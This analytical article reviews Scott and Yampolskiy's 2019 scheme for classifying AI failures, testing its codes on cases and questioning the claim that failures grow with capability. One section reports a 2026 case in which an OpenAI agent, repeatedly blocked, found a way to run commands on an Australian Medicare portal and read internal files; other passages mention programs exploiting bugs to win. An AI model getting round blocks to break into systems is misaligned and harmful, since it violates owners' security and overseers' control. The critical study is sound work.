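# Scott and Yampolskiy's Classification of AI Failures

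## The paper and what it counts as an AI failure

Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, proposed a scheme for classifying artificial intelligence (AI) failures, from a Microsoft chatbot that began making racist statements within hours to a factory robot that crushed a worker. They describe each failure by its consequences, how far a human intended it, how hard it would have been to prevent, and the stage of the product's life at which the fault arose. Nearly all of their reported cases date from 2016 to 2019, some years before chatbots like ChatGPT became widely used.

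The paper lists Peter J. Scott's affiliation as the Next Wave Institute in the United States. Roman V. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville in Kentucky and, according to the biography published with Mind Matters' *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually* (2020), the founding director of its Cyber Security Lab. They posted a preprint in July 2019, then published the paper in *Delphi – Interdisciplinary Review of Emerging Technologies*, volume 2, issue 4, pages 186 to 199. Some citations date it to 2020, but the publisher dates the issue to 2019.

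Scott and Yampolskiy had two aims for their classification. They wanted it to help people choose a response once they had placed a failure in a category, and to help development teams aim their risk assessments better and so have fewer failures. The first aim has not yet been met. They concede in their conclusion that they recommend no remedies for the categories, and they hope only that the scheme will make remedies easier to develop. The paper has a short section on responses, but most of it is about privacy tools, such as one that clicks every advertisement in the background to confuse trackers, and they don't match any of the tools to a category.

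### Earlier lists of what goes wrong

Scott and Yampolskiy's 2019 paper reprints a list of ten sources of computer failure from the work of Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International whose book *Computer-Related Risks* (1995) covers failures in everything from trains to robotics. The ten are mistakes in the requirements, flaws in system design, chip and wiring faults, program bugs, slips by users, wilful misuse, equipment malfunction, natural causes and acts of God, faulty analysis, and trouble with maintenance, upgrades or decommissioning.

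Scott and Yampolskiy found this list too broad in some respects and too narrow in others. Hardware was outside their scope, and they thought it mattered less as software became independent of the machine it runs on. They also wanted to divide software more finely.

Scott and Yampolskiy also looked at a tree of computer misuse techniques that Neumann drew up with Donn Parker in 1989. One of their two complaints was that the tree is a set of descriptors rather than a true taxonomy, because a single misuse can involve techniques from several classes. This is a strange objection, since their own scheme often puts one case in several places. For example, they assign the Therac-25 radiation overdoses of the 1980s to three different stages of the product's life.

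Their other complaint was that "misuse" implies a deliberate act, so the tree misses failures caused by accidental oversight. But in a 1991 conference address, printed in *Computer Security* by Neumann, Murray and colleagues, Neumann said that misuse may originate intentionally or accidentally, and he described the 1989 classification as covering flaws open to "malicious or accidental exploitation". The tree may still be a poor fit for AI, but this reason for dropping it looks weak. Lindqvist and Jonsson (1997), in *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions*, kept the tree and refined parts of it, though they were classifying break-ins, where accidents are hardly an issue.

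Scott and Yampolskiy built on a scheme from Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), a paper for a 2016 workshop. It classifies the ways an AI system can become dangerous by timing and cause. The system acquires its bad properties either before or after deployment. The external causes are deliberate acts, mistakes and the system's surroundings, and the only internal cause is the system modifying itself. The two timings and four causes give eight pathways, and Yampolskiy provides examples of each.

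| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | An insider sabotages the code | Programmers give the system goals that clash with human values | Scientists extract an unknown AI from an extraterrestrial signal | A "seed" AI improves itself and begins to pursue its own goals |
| After deployment | A hacker flips a sign, and a system for curing cancer maximises it | The system misinterprets a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that kept the system friendly | A self-improving AI strips out the friendliness its makers added |

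Some of these are far from anything an engineer has had to deal with, and Yampolskiy grants that in reality problems can enter at both stages. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review and database of AI risks, still uses the grid as the starting point for a taxonomy of causes, partly because it was simple and its paper was the fifth most cited of those under review. Using a language model to write fake news for political gain, for instance, falls under "on purpose, after deployment".

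The 2019 scheme expands the old grid's two timings into six stages and turns its causes into degrees of human intention. It drops the separate column for dangers that a system creates on its own, so these must now be classified by what a human did or failed to foresee.

### Failure, error and harm

Scott and Yampolskiy take their definition of failure from safety engineering, specifically Nancy Leveson's 1995 book *Safeware*. A failure happens when a system or component does not or cannot perform its expected function for a specified time under specified environmental conditions. An error is a static condition that may lead to a failure. For example, a wrong line of code is an error for as long as it remains in the program, and the failure happens when the program runs and does the wrong thing.

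Scott and Yampolskiy print "expected function" in this definition, but Ladkin (1998), in a critique of how safety engineers define hazard and risk, quotes the same definition from Leveson's book with "intended function". The difference matters because whoever designed or commissioned a system decides its intended function, and in a well-run project one can look it up. Its expected function depends on whose expectations count, which Scott and Yampolskiy never settle. They could be the designer's, the user's, or those of a bystander who never wanted the system.

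Leveson also distinguished failure from harm. Ladkin reports that she defined an accident separately, as an undesired and unplanned event that results in some specified level of loss, and left the analyst to define what counts as a loss. A toy system in Ladkin's paper has about a one in ten chance of reaching its goal and about a one in three chance of causing a loss, so in more than half of its runs it fails without doing damage. A system can also hurt people by doing exactly what its makers intended.

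Scott and Yampolskiy quote Leveson's definition of an accident only to explain why their use of "accidental" differs from hers. Their scheme covers harm under "consequences", which they say need not be negative. So a failure in their scheme need not cause harm, and they sometimes treat harm as enough to make something a failure, as their examples will show.

### A wide net and a narrow one

"AI" is no easier to define than "failure", and Scott and Yampolskiy choose not to define it because, they argue, what people call AI keeps changing. Once a technique becomes commonplace, it gets a less glamorous name, such as "machine vision". Scott and Yampolskiy quote John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more." A catalogue limited to what people currently call AI would lose its older entries over time. They therefore cast what they call a wide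 net, and include failures of ordinary-looking software that is similar enough to AI to hint at how AI might fail.

This seems reasonable, but "close enough" needs a test. The paper contains one, though it is easy to miss among the definitions. Scott and Yampolskiy borrow Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's description of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They propose to judge how instructive a software failure is by how far the software was applying intelligence, even in the narrowest sense. If they had applied this test to each of their cases, they would have had to exclude several.

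Yampolskiy had used much stricter rules in earlier work. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) gave a dated list of AI failures. The listed co-author, M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, is presumably a joke. *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2018) presented the work again as a first attempt at a public data set of such failures.

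The 2016 list includes only "failures of intended intelligence", meaning mistakes made by the intelligence that a system's makers wanted it to have. It excludes hacking and all other intentional causes, and it records only the first occurrence of each failure. In principle, it also excludes the accidents that industrial robots have caused since their early days, because those had nothing to do with the robots' intelligence. But it does include a 2015 case in which a robot killed a man at a car plant.

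Without rules like these, there is no obvious limit to what counts as an AI failure. At the extreme, as Yampolskiy and Spellchecker point out, any program with an "if statement" is a narrow AI (an AI built for one domain), and all of its bugs are AI failures. Yampolskiy repeated the strict rules in Mind Matters in July 2020, a year after the broader 2019 paper, and this time named bugs in code and mistakes in design among the causes that disqualify a case. The 2019 paper includes many examples of both, along with deliberate attacks such as the hacking of rental scooters to display obscene messages.

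So Yampolskiy was using two incompatible rules at about the same time. This can be defended because the two lists do different jobs. A classification scheme benefits from varied cases, including awkward ones that test it, while a timeline needs a consistent rule, because otherwise the number of failures may rise only because the definition has broadened. The cases in the 2019 paper can't simply be added to the earlier lists as further evidence of a trend.

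The earlier work also separated mistakes in the learning phase from mistakes in the performance phase, a distinction the 2019 scheme dropped. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's example of a learning mistake is a much-repeated story about a vision system that was supposed to recognise tanks but learned to tell apart the backgrounds of the pictures. The six stages of the later scheme come from general software development, and learning isn't one of them. If the aim was to say what is peculiar to AI failures, dropping this distinction was probably a mistake.

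### Cases that strain the definition

One of the failures Scott and Yampolskiy report is Chinese software that blocks mention of the Tiananmen Square massacre on social media. They acknowledge that the software has exactly the effect its users intend, but they count it as a failure because many Western observers would consider its effects bad for society.

By Leveson's definition, at least as Ladkin quotes it, this is not a failure. It becomes one only if the "expected" function is what outside observers want the software to do, and then observers in London and Beijing can disagree about whether the same program has failed. Yampolskiy had run into this problem in 2015, when he imagined one AI that the Islamic State builds to enforce Sharia law and another that the West builds to enforce liberal democracy. Both work as designed, and each side considers the other's malevolent. He classified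 them as mistakes made before deployment, which seems out of place because nobody has made a mistake. That earlier treatment was even-handed, and it concerned the word "dangerous", which can reasonably depend on who is in danger. The 2019 paper keeps only the Western side of the comparison and applies it to "failure", a word whose meaning depends less on who is judging.

The censorship can still be harmful. Scott and Yampolskiy could have made their point in Leveson's terms by saying that the software works and the people it silences suffer a loss. An analyst who says this has to state what counts as a loss, whereas calling the censorship a "failure" makes a moral judgement sound technical.

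The Intel case has a different problem, which is that the bug was in hardware. A design flaw in years' worth of Intel's chips allowed violations of memory protection, the barrier that stops one program from reading another's data. Scott and Yampolskiy cite press coverage of ZombieLoad, a flaw made public in May 2019, and present the case as a sign that "much AI is not yet mature". AI programs run on such chips, but so do other programs, and the bug has nothing to do with pursuing goals or learning from data. They had also ruled hardware out of scope a few pages earlier, when they set aside Neumann's list, which has an entry for chip flaws that fits the Intel bug. Whether the bug counts as a failure is doubtful too, because under the paper's definitions a flaw in a chip is an error and the failure would be an actual breach.

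Another example is a digital currency exchange that lost $137 million because the only person who held the master password died. This case seems to involve neither an AI nor a malfunction. The password system worked as intended, and the failure was a management decision to let one person hold the only copy. Scott and Yampolskiy offer the case as an example of brittleness. An AI system could depend on a single person in the same way, but so could a system without AI, such as a bank vault. They give the case no codes, so the reader doesn't learn where it would go in their scheme.

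Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which appears in the same paragraph of the paper, is an AI failure on any reading of the term. Tay did something its makers did not intend, the results offended people, and the fault lay in what it learned from other Twitter users. By contrast, the Intel bug was unintended behaviour that didn't involve AI, and the censorship software caused harm without malfunctioning. The exchange case involved a large loss but had very little else in common with an AI failure.

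Scott and Yampolskiy also list systems with which nothing has gone wrong yet. Researchers predicted medical conditions from people's Facebook posts, others identified people by their gait, and a US government program tries to pick out potential terrorists among air passengers. Scott and Yampolskiy call these failures "latent" and derive them from what Yampolskiy calls the Fundamental Theorem of Security, which is that no system is 100 per cent secure. But they had defined failure as an event to distinguish it from a condition that may lead to one, and a latent failure is such a condition.

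A few entries seem to be clear successes. The creator of Tierra, an artificial-life program, did not expect higher life forms from it for years, but it produced complex ecological systems on its first successful run. Tierra may resemble the Therac-25 only in that it did not do what people expected.

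## The four dimensions of the scheme, tested on cases

Scott and Yampolskiy tag most of their cases with two- and three-letter codes. The table lists all 23. Confusingly, the code AI means "intentional".

| Dimension | What it records | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | The kind of effect, and who feels it | Individuals: CIP physical, CIM mental, CIE emotional, CIF financial. Corporations: CCF financial, CCC cultural. Communities: CYF financial, CYS social, CYC cultural |
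| Agency | The degree of human intention | AA accidental, AN negligent, AI intentional, AM malicious |
| Preventability | How hard the failure would have been to prevent | PT trivially preventable, PS preventable with some difficulty, PD preventable with great difficulty, PU unpreventable |
| Lifecycle stage | When the fault entered the product | LC concept, LD design, LE development, LT testing, LO operation, LG decommissioning |

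A mental consequence is a change in what someone believes, as when fake news persuades a reader. Emotional consequences include the low mood of people who see an AI take over a role they thought was safe. Social consequences are changes in how groups or organisations behave, and cultural ones are changes in their values, norms or language. Here, a corporation is a business of any size, and a community is any group that people organise for another purpose, from a family to a nation.

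The lifecycle codes come from ordinary software development, where people often claim that fixing an error costs ten times as much at each stage as at the one before. If that is right, fixing a design fault during operation costs a thousand times as much as fixing it during design. Scott and Yampolskiy added the concept stage, which covers whether the product was a good idea, and decommissioning, which covers the problems of getting rid of it. None of their cases has the decommissioning code.

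Choosing one code from each dimension gives 9 × 4 × 4 × 6 = 864 combinations, and there are many more in practice because a failure can have several codes from the same dimension. That is too many to write a separate response for each, so any remedies would have to be matched to single codes, such as one set for faults in testing and another for malicious attacks.

### Accidental, negligent, intentional, malicious

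Scott and Yampolskiy define an accidental failure as one that "was not foreseen and could not reasonably have been foreseen". A negligent failure was "not foreseen but could (and perhaps should) have been foreseen". An intentional failure is "deliberately caused, but not with malicious intent", and the person who caused it may have wanted a more benign effect. A malicious failure is one that somebody started in order to do damage, whether or not the resulting damage was the damage they intended. Scott and Yampolskiy add that none of these labels implies a legal judgement.

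Scott and Yampolskiy use "accidental" more narrowly than engineers do. Leveson's definition of an accident includes events that are "not necessarily unexpected", such as car crashes, which everyone knows will sometimes happen. In the 2019 scheme, a crash is negligent if someone could reasonably have foreseen it.

The change usefully separates bad luck from carelessness, but it leaves no category for a company that foresees its product will sometimes hurt people and sells it anyway. The failure isn't accidental or negligent, because both definitions require that nobody foresaw it, and it isn't really intentional, because the company didn't set out to cause it. Criminal lawyers call this recklessness, and it may be the most important category for commercial AI, where companies often release products with known faults.

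### Four cases decoded

These are the codes for four of the paper's best-known cases, written out in words.

| Case | Consequence | Agency | Preventability | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 radiation overdoses | Physical, individuals | Negligent | Some difficulty | Design, development, operation |
| Uber test car kills a pedestrian, 2018 | Physical, individuals | Negligent | Some difficulty | Testing |
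| Stock market "flash crash", 2010 | Financial, individuals and corporations | Accidental and malicious | Great difficulty | Design, testing |
| Microsoft's Tay chatbot, 2016 | Social, communities | Accidental | Some difficulty | Concept or design |

The Uber case may fall into the gap. Citing a press report from May 2018, Scott and Yampolskiy explain that the car's software dismissed the pedestrian as a false positive. Engineers had made it ignore more detections because reacting to too many false positives made the ride jerky. Anyone who makes that change can see that the car might ignore a person. If the engineers did see this and accepted the risk, "negligent" is the wrong code, and the scheme has no code that fits.

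In the flash crash, the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent for 36 minutes. The case has two agency codes because two groups of people were involved. Programmers had not prepared their trading algorithms for large volumes of strategically placed trades, and whoever placed the trades did so with malice. Listing both codes is sensible, but the tag doesn't show whether the malice lay with the programmers or with an outsider.

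Tay's "accidental" tag is harder to defend. It means that nobody could reasonably have foreseen that Twitter users would teach the chatbot to be offensive, but it seems Microsoft could have.

### Severity and scale

Scott and Yampolskiy's scheme has no code for severity. They gave the same four codes, CIP, AN, PS and LT, to the Uber death and to a case in which an Amazon warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray. They plainly care about severity, since they call the bear spray a "more benign" outcome than a factory worker's impalement. But CIP covers physical consequences from inconvenience to loss of life, and they also gave it to a case in which a robot vacuum cleaner spread dog mess around a house.

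The codes don't show whether an effect was good or bad either. In the film *Her*, people form relationships with virtual assistants and mostly benefit from them. The film's only consequence code is CIE. Scott and Yampolskiy also gave CIE, along with a financial code, to a case in which a Chinese facial recognition system mistook a photograph of a woman on the side of a bus for the woman herself and publicly shamed her as a jaywalker.

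Physical harm has a code only for individuals, so the destruction of a city would be coded CIP, perhaps with the financial, social and cultural codes for communities. Scott and Yampolskiy partly anticipate this, saying that "individuals" can mean anything from one person to the whole human race, and that the grouping shows where the failure was aimed rather than how many people it affected. But most of their cases are accidental or negligent, so the failure wasn't aimed at anyone.

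Scott and Yampolskiy do consider severity and scale in a separate chart, which they describe as qualitative and not drawn to scale. It covers five future scenarios: autonomous weapons, automation of jobs, loss of control over complex AI, apparently conscious AI, and machines that copy themselves. Even a rough version of those two axes would have improved the codes for real cases. Without them, someone could tag every AI failure for a decade and still be unable to say whether failures were getting worse, which is half of what Yampolskiy predicts.

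### Would two people choose the same codes?

Scott and Yampolskiy concede that judgements of agency and preventability are unavoidably subjective. They report no test of whether other people would choose the same codes, and their own choices are inconsistent.

The coding is uneven even for consequences, which ought to be the most factual part. For example, the case of a Tesla that crashed fatally after asking its driver to take over has a code for corporate financial loss, but the Uber case doesn't, though a fatal crash is expensive for either company.

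The biased systems are a more serious problem for the scheme. Scott and Yampolskiy code facial recognition that could not detect black people, or labelled them as gorillas, as negligent. They blame a lack of training data and implicit bias. They code biased hiring software and COMPAS, a system for predicting reoffending, as accidental. Yet they say that AI bias often comes from inadequate exposure to diversity, which is much the same cause they give for the facial recognition failures. They also cite a report's conclusion that AIs trained on hiring decisions would copy or amplify human bias, so it's hard to see why nobody could have foreseen the problem in hiring software.

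They also say that agency is independent of preventability. This is doubtful, because whether a failure is accidental or negligent depends on what people could have foreseen, and a failure that nobody can foresee is difficult to prevent. The table checks the claim against their own tags by counting how often each pair of codes occurs. They attach 43 sets of codes to reported failures, and some sets cover several cases. The total is 44 because the flash crash counts twice.

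| | Trivial | Some difficulty | Great difficulty | Unpreventable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | 1 | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Negligent | 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Intentional | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Malicious | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Scott and Yampolskiy classify 12 of the 19 accidental failures as preventable trivially or with only some difficulty. So in most of these cases, they think the failure could have been prevented fairly easily even though nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.

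An accidental failure can be trivially preventable, because a general precaution can prevent a failure that no one predicted in detail. The one accidental failure that Scott and Yampolskiy call trivially preventable was a typo that made a computer game's AI opponent much too easy to beat. Nobody could have foreseen that particular typo, but programmers are known to make typos, and routine testing catches many of them. However, the failure then looks negligent as well, because someone could have foreseen a failure of that general kind. Whether to code it as accidental or negligent depends on how specific the foresight has to be, and the definitions don't settle that.

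The claim that the two dimensions are independent is more convincing for foreseeable failures. People can foresee that facial recognition will sometimes misidentify people and still find this very hard to prevent. So the two dimensions measure different things, but a coder who has chosen "accidental" should find it harder to justify "trivially preventable".

Preventability also depends on who would have to prevent the failure. Scott and Yampolskiy call China's censorship software trivially preventable, presumably because its users could choose not to censor. They call exaggerated publicity for robots such as Sophia unpreventable, although it is just as deliberate. That publicity is unpreventable only for other people in the AI field, since the publicists themselves could stop.

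Several people could easily have tested agreement by coding the same cases separately and comparing results. Two people who picked agency codes at random, in the proportions of the table, would agree about a third of the time (0.43² + 0.34² + 0.14² + 0.09² ≈ 0.33), so the coders would have to agree well above that rate.

### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, using a model that lacked the safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had asked the agent how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria.

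Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server.

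Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026) that the agent had been blocked repeatedly and found a way around the blocks, and that there was no evidence that individuals had been affected. Stanciuc reports that the agent took login credentials, but OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, by email that it had found no evidence of this.

The consequence codes fit this case loosely. Services Australia isn't a business, so it counts as a community. The investigation cost public money (CYF), and the government set up a taskforce and a review, which is arguably a change in how organisations behave (CYS). The scheme has no code for the breach of confidentiality itself.

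Negligent (AN) seems the right agency code for the breach. As far as anyone has reported, nobody at OpenAI told the agent to break in, so the code must be accidental or negligent. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) calls the breach "a new kind of cyber incident", which would favour accidental, but Scott and Yampolskiy had already filled a page of their 2019 paper with programs that reached their goals by exploiting bugs and loopholes. One won games of noughts and crosses by requesting moves so far away that its opponents crashed. A company that gives a model access to the live internet without the usual safeguards could reasonably foresee something similar.

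Preventability is probably PS. OpenAI could have kept the model off the live internet or watched it more closely, and Services Australia could have prevented the breach by closing the hole in its server. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ax Sharma, a security researcher who thought the main lesson was how long everyone took to notice. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, nearly two months after it happened.

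The lifecycle stage is hard to assign because the scheme assumes one product with one history, and this case involves two products. OpenAI says its models accessed the government sites "during internal training and evaluation", which points to development and testing (LE, LT). The portal was in full operation, and its vulnerability arose at some stage of its own lifecycle.

The full tag is CYF, CYS, AN, PS, LE, LT. A faulty web crawler that reached the same files by accident during a test could have exactly the same tag. The tag omits the most worrying part of the case, which is that the agent was pursuing an answer and, when one agency's site blocked it, tried another site and found a way in. The scheme can't record this because "agency" in the scheme means only human intention. This is true even of the *Terminator* films. Scott and Yampolskiy describe their plot as an AI that becomes self-aware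 and attempts to destroy humanity, and they code it as negligent and intentional but not malicious.

Looking only at people is defensible, because no court can usefully punish a program and the scheme keeps attention on those who can be held responsible. But a team that wants to prevent the next breach also needs to know what the agent was trying to do and how it reacted to obstacles. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep material that would help, including activity logs and information about the tools an agent uses. A fifth dimension for the system's own behaviour could record the goal it was pursuing without taking a view on whether it had intentions in the human sense.

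### Later schemes

The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists the Medicare breach as Incident 1707. This public database collects reports of harm and near-harm from AI, and several later schemes were designed for its entries.

Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor published the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy in 2022. For each incident, coders record what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault caused the failure. News reports rarely settle the technical questions, so coders can mark an answer as known or potential. The 2019 scheme has no such marking, so readers can't tell a guess from a finding.

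The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University bases its taxonomy on harm. The taxonomy covers who was harmed, whether the harm was tangible, such as an injury, or intangible, such as discrimination, and whether it happened or only could have. The harm must be linked to the AI system's behaviour, but the system doesn't have to malfunction. The Tiananmen censorship software could therefore count as harmful without having to be classed as a failure.

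The causal taxonomy in MIT's AI risk repository, which grew out of Yampolskiy's 2015 grid and not the 2019 scheme, classifies risks by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether they arose before or after deployment. "Intentional" here means that the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, which can apply to an AI. The Medicare breach would probably be classified as caused by AI, intentional and before deployment. This classification captures what the 2019 codes miss, but the taxonomy merges accidents and negligence into a single "unintentional" category.

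Yampolskiy soon moved to a different approach. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) set out a framework for examining a system before it fails. It draws on normal accident theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend tightly on one another. They look for dangerous properties of the whole system instead of a root cause and suggest safety measures for those properties, which the 2019 paper had not done for its categories.

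They also made some use of the older scheme. Their summary replaces "intentional" with "innocuous", an odd word for deliberate acts that include mass censorship. They also describe the scheme as sorting failures by problem source, such as design flaws and equipment malfunction, but that list is Neumann's, and the 2019 paper set it aside.

Williams and Yampolskiy then reviewed the agency behind all 92 incidents in the AI Incident Database at the time. They found some malicious intent in eight, and inferred that most AI incidents happen by accident. This doesn't follow if "accident" has its 2019 meaning, because they don't break down the other 84, which could include any number of negligent or deliberate failures. In two of the eight, they thought the AI itself could be seen as the malicious agent. One was a video game AI that exploited a bug to overpower human players, and the other was a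 group of bots that fought over edits to Wikipedia. The 2019 definition of agency doesn't allow for a malicious AI, so Yampolskiy had departed within two years from the definition he wrote with Scott.

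## The argument that failures grow with capability

In 2016, three years before Scott and Yampolskiy published their classification, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker wrote that AI failures and premeditated malevolent incidents "will increase in frequency and severity proportionate to AIs' capability". This prediction, which can be called the growth thesis, doesn't depend on the classification.

The 2016 paper also makes a weaker claim, that failures "steadily increase" as AIs become more capable, which Yampolskiy repeated in the abstract of his 2018 paper. The stronger "proportionate" version implies that if capability doubles, failures double too. Checking this requires a measure of capability, which the 2016 paper doesn't provide.

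Scott was not an author of either paper. When Scott and Yampolskiy wrote together in 2019, they credited the 2018 timeline with showing "an exponentially increasing frequency and severity" of failures. They didn't put their own cases in order of date, because nearly all of them came from the same few years. Their paper therefore makes the catalogue longer without testing the trend. It does add one of the four claims that support the growth thesis:

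- An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X (2016).
- People can give larger tasks to more complex systems, so failures have larger consequences (2019).
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would work across domains, will have all the failures of narrow AI and new ones as well (2016).
- The timeline of past failures already shows an exponential trend (2016).

### The timeline

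The timeline is the only data behind the thesis. The 2016 version has 16 entries.

| Year | Failures listed |
|---|---|
| 1959 | The General Problem Solver can't solve real-world problems |
| 1982 | Software for making discoveries learns to cheat |
| 1983 | A nuclear early warning system reports an attack that isn't happening |
| 2010 | Trading software causes the flash crash |
| 2011 | An assistant told to "call me an ambulance" starts calling the user Ambulance |
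| 2013 | Image recognition networks see objects in noise |
| 2015 | Automatic email replies are inappropriate; a factory robot kills a man; image tagging labels black people as gorillas; a filter lets adult content through |
| 2016 | Software for predicting reoffending is racially biased; computer game characters design unauthorised superweapons; a patrol robot hits a child; a champion-level Go program loses a game; a self-driving car has a fatal accident; Tay becomes abusive |

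A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double. The cumulative number of failures on this list took 30 years to double from three to six, between 1983 and 2013, and then passed 12 within three more years. That looks more like a long flat stretch followed by a jump, and growing capability is only one possible cause of the jump.

Memory may also have skewed the list toward recent failures. Yampolskiy compiled it in 2016 and thanked his Facebook and Twitter contacts for sending him examples. They were probably more likely to send him recent news than a fault from 1994.

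The list also has no failures between 1983 and 2010. In Mind Matters, Yampolskiy suggested that the timeline reflects events such as the "AI winter", when interest and funding fell. If he's right, the number of failures depends at least partly on how much AI people were building, which isn't the same as how capable it was.

Yampolskiy counted only the first failure of each kind, which should have made growth in failures harder to find. But the result depends on how narrowly one defines a kind. He counted a Go program's loss of one game in a 2016 match as a new kind of failure, although programs had been losing board games for decades. The paper also lists that match among AI's successes, because the program won it overall.

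The Mind Matters list has 20 entries, and three of the four additions date from 2015 or 2016. It stops in 2016, although Yampolskiy published it in July 2020. He admits that one could extend such a list "almost infinitely", so the pattern it shows depends heavily on what he chose to include.

The list doesn't measure severity, and its order doesn't suggest that failures were getting worse. The nuclear false alarm, which had the most at stake, comes third. The 2018 version ends with a shop robot that gave unhelpful answers. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it told customers looking for cheese that "cheese is in the fridges".

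The 2016 list's selection rules partly explain why harm appears to grow from a false alarm that didn't start a war to the failures of 2015 and 2016, which killed two people. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker excluded early industrial robot accidents. Scott and Yampolskiy cite one from 1984, in which a 2,500-pound robot killed its operator. If the list had included that death, as it did the factory death of 2015, its first fatality would have come three decades earlier.

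The list can't support the prediction about malevolent incidents, because it excludes intentional causes. It does include the flash crash, which Scott and Yampolskiy later coded as partly malicious.

Yampolskiy has since stated the thesis more strongly. In a June 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he claimed that AI accidents "always are proportionate to capabilities" and said he had stopped collecting cases because there were too many. Routledge's page for his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, lists a chapter called "Accidents". His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the 2016 prediction to support its argument that people can't control advanced AI, but an untested prediction isn't evidence for that argument.

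### Does every AI eventually fail?

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker generalise from their list that "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X". They predict, for example, that joke-writing software will sometimes be unfunny and that AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients in ways a human doctor would not. These predictions are very safe because they give no deadline or failure rate, and a single bad joke would confirm the first one.

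Scott and Yampolskiy make a similar claim in the Fundamental Theorem of Security: "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." They support it with a long list of examples, such as picked locks, forged money and hijacked aeroplanes, but they don't prove it. No observation could refute it, because a system that has never failed could still fail later. Yampolskiy called it a "thesis" in 2018, which is a better word, but the 2019 paper went back to "theorem".

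Simple mathematics supports the idea. If a system has the same chance *p* of failing each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent after 1,000 uses and over 99.99 per cent after 10,000.

However, this assumes that *p* stays the same. If engineers start with a 1 per cent chance of failure per year and halve it every year, the yearly chances are 1 per cent, 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and so on, which never add up to more than 2 per cent. Such a system will probably never fail.

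Yampolskiy said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that engineers can get closer to perfect safety but never reach it. He argued that a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years will still run into a problem. That is about 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions, so even one error in a trillion would mean about three million errors. This is a good reason not to expect perfection from such a system, but most of the errors might be harmless, and many systems make far fewer decisions.

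Williams and Yampolskiy quote the safety researchers Shrivastava and colleagues, who write that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes". An accident that is certain in the long run may still take far longer to happen than the system will be in use.

Even if every AI eventually fails, that doesn't show that more capable systems fail more often, because it applies equally to a spell checker and a superintelligence.

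### More failures, but fewer per use

"Frequency" can mean the number of failures or the number per use, and the first can rise while the second falls. Suppose people use an AI system 1,000 times and it fails 1 per cent of the time, which makes 10 failures. Its makers then reduce the failure rate to 0.01 per cent. Because the system works better, people use it 1,000,000 times, and it fails 100 times.

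Suppose each failure of the old system cost $1,000, and each failure of the new one costs $100,000 because people trust it with bigger jobs. The total loss rises a thousandfold, from $10,000 to $10 million, but the average loss per use is still $10. Someone deciding whether to use the system cares mostly about the average loss, but a government may care more about the total.

Something like this may be happening. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates that, for the most advanced AI systems, an index of incidents grew by about 100 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of use grew by about 350 per cent a year. Over those two years, incidents grew about fourfold and use about 20-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent.

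Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period to support strong conclusions. The analysis also comes from the lead author's employer, an AI insurance company with a commercial interest in whether AI risks look insurable.

If "frequency" means the number of failures, the growth thesis is probably true, but largely because people use AI more. If it means the failure rate, these estimates are evidence against the thesis.

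Yampolskiy and Lex Fridman, the podcast's host, seem to have talked past each other on this in 2024. Fridman thought automation had made plane crashes much less common. Yampolskiy replied by asking whether anyone would approve cars if an inventor presented them today as something that "kills 100,000 Americans every year". Fridman put the real figure at 30,000 to 40,000 and wanted to compare it with the miles people travel and the benefits they get.

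Williams and Yampolskiy concede that technologies tend to have fewer and less catastrophic failures as they mature. They attribute this to a shrinking "knowledge gap" between how widely people use a technology and how well they understand it. This suggests a more plausible version of the growth thesis, in which failures increase when use grows faster than understanding. More capable AI can widen the gap because people adopt it quickly and it is harder to understand, but better research or slower adoption could narrow it again.

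### Larger tasks, larger losses

The best part of the argument is probably the one the 2019 paper adds. Scott and Yampolskiy reason that people may assign larger tasks to more complex systems, so their failures matter more. A program that tells a bad joke does no harm, but employee screening software can select the wrong candidates, and a system that protects a national power grid can let an attack through.

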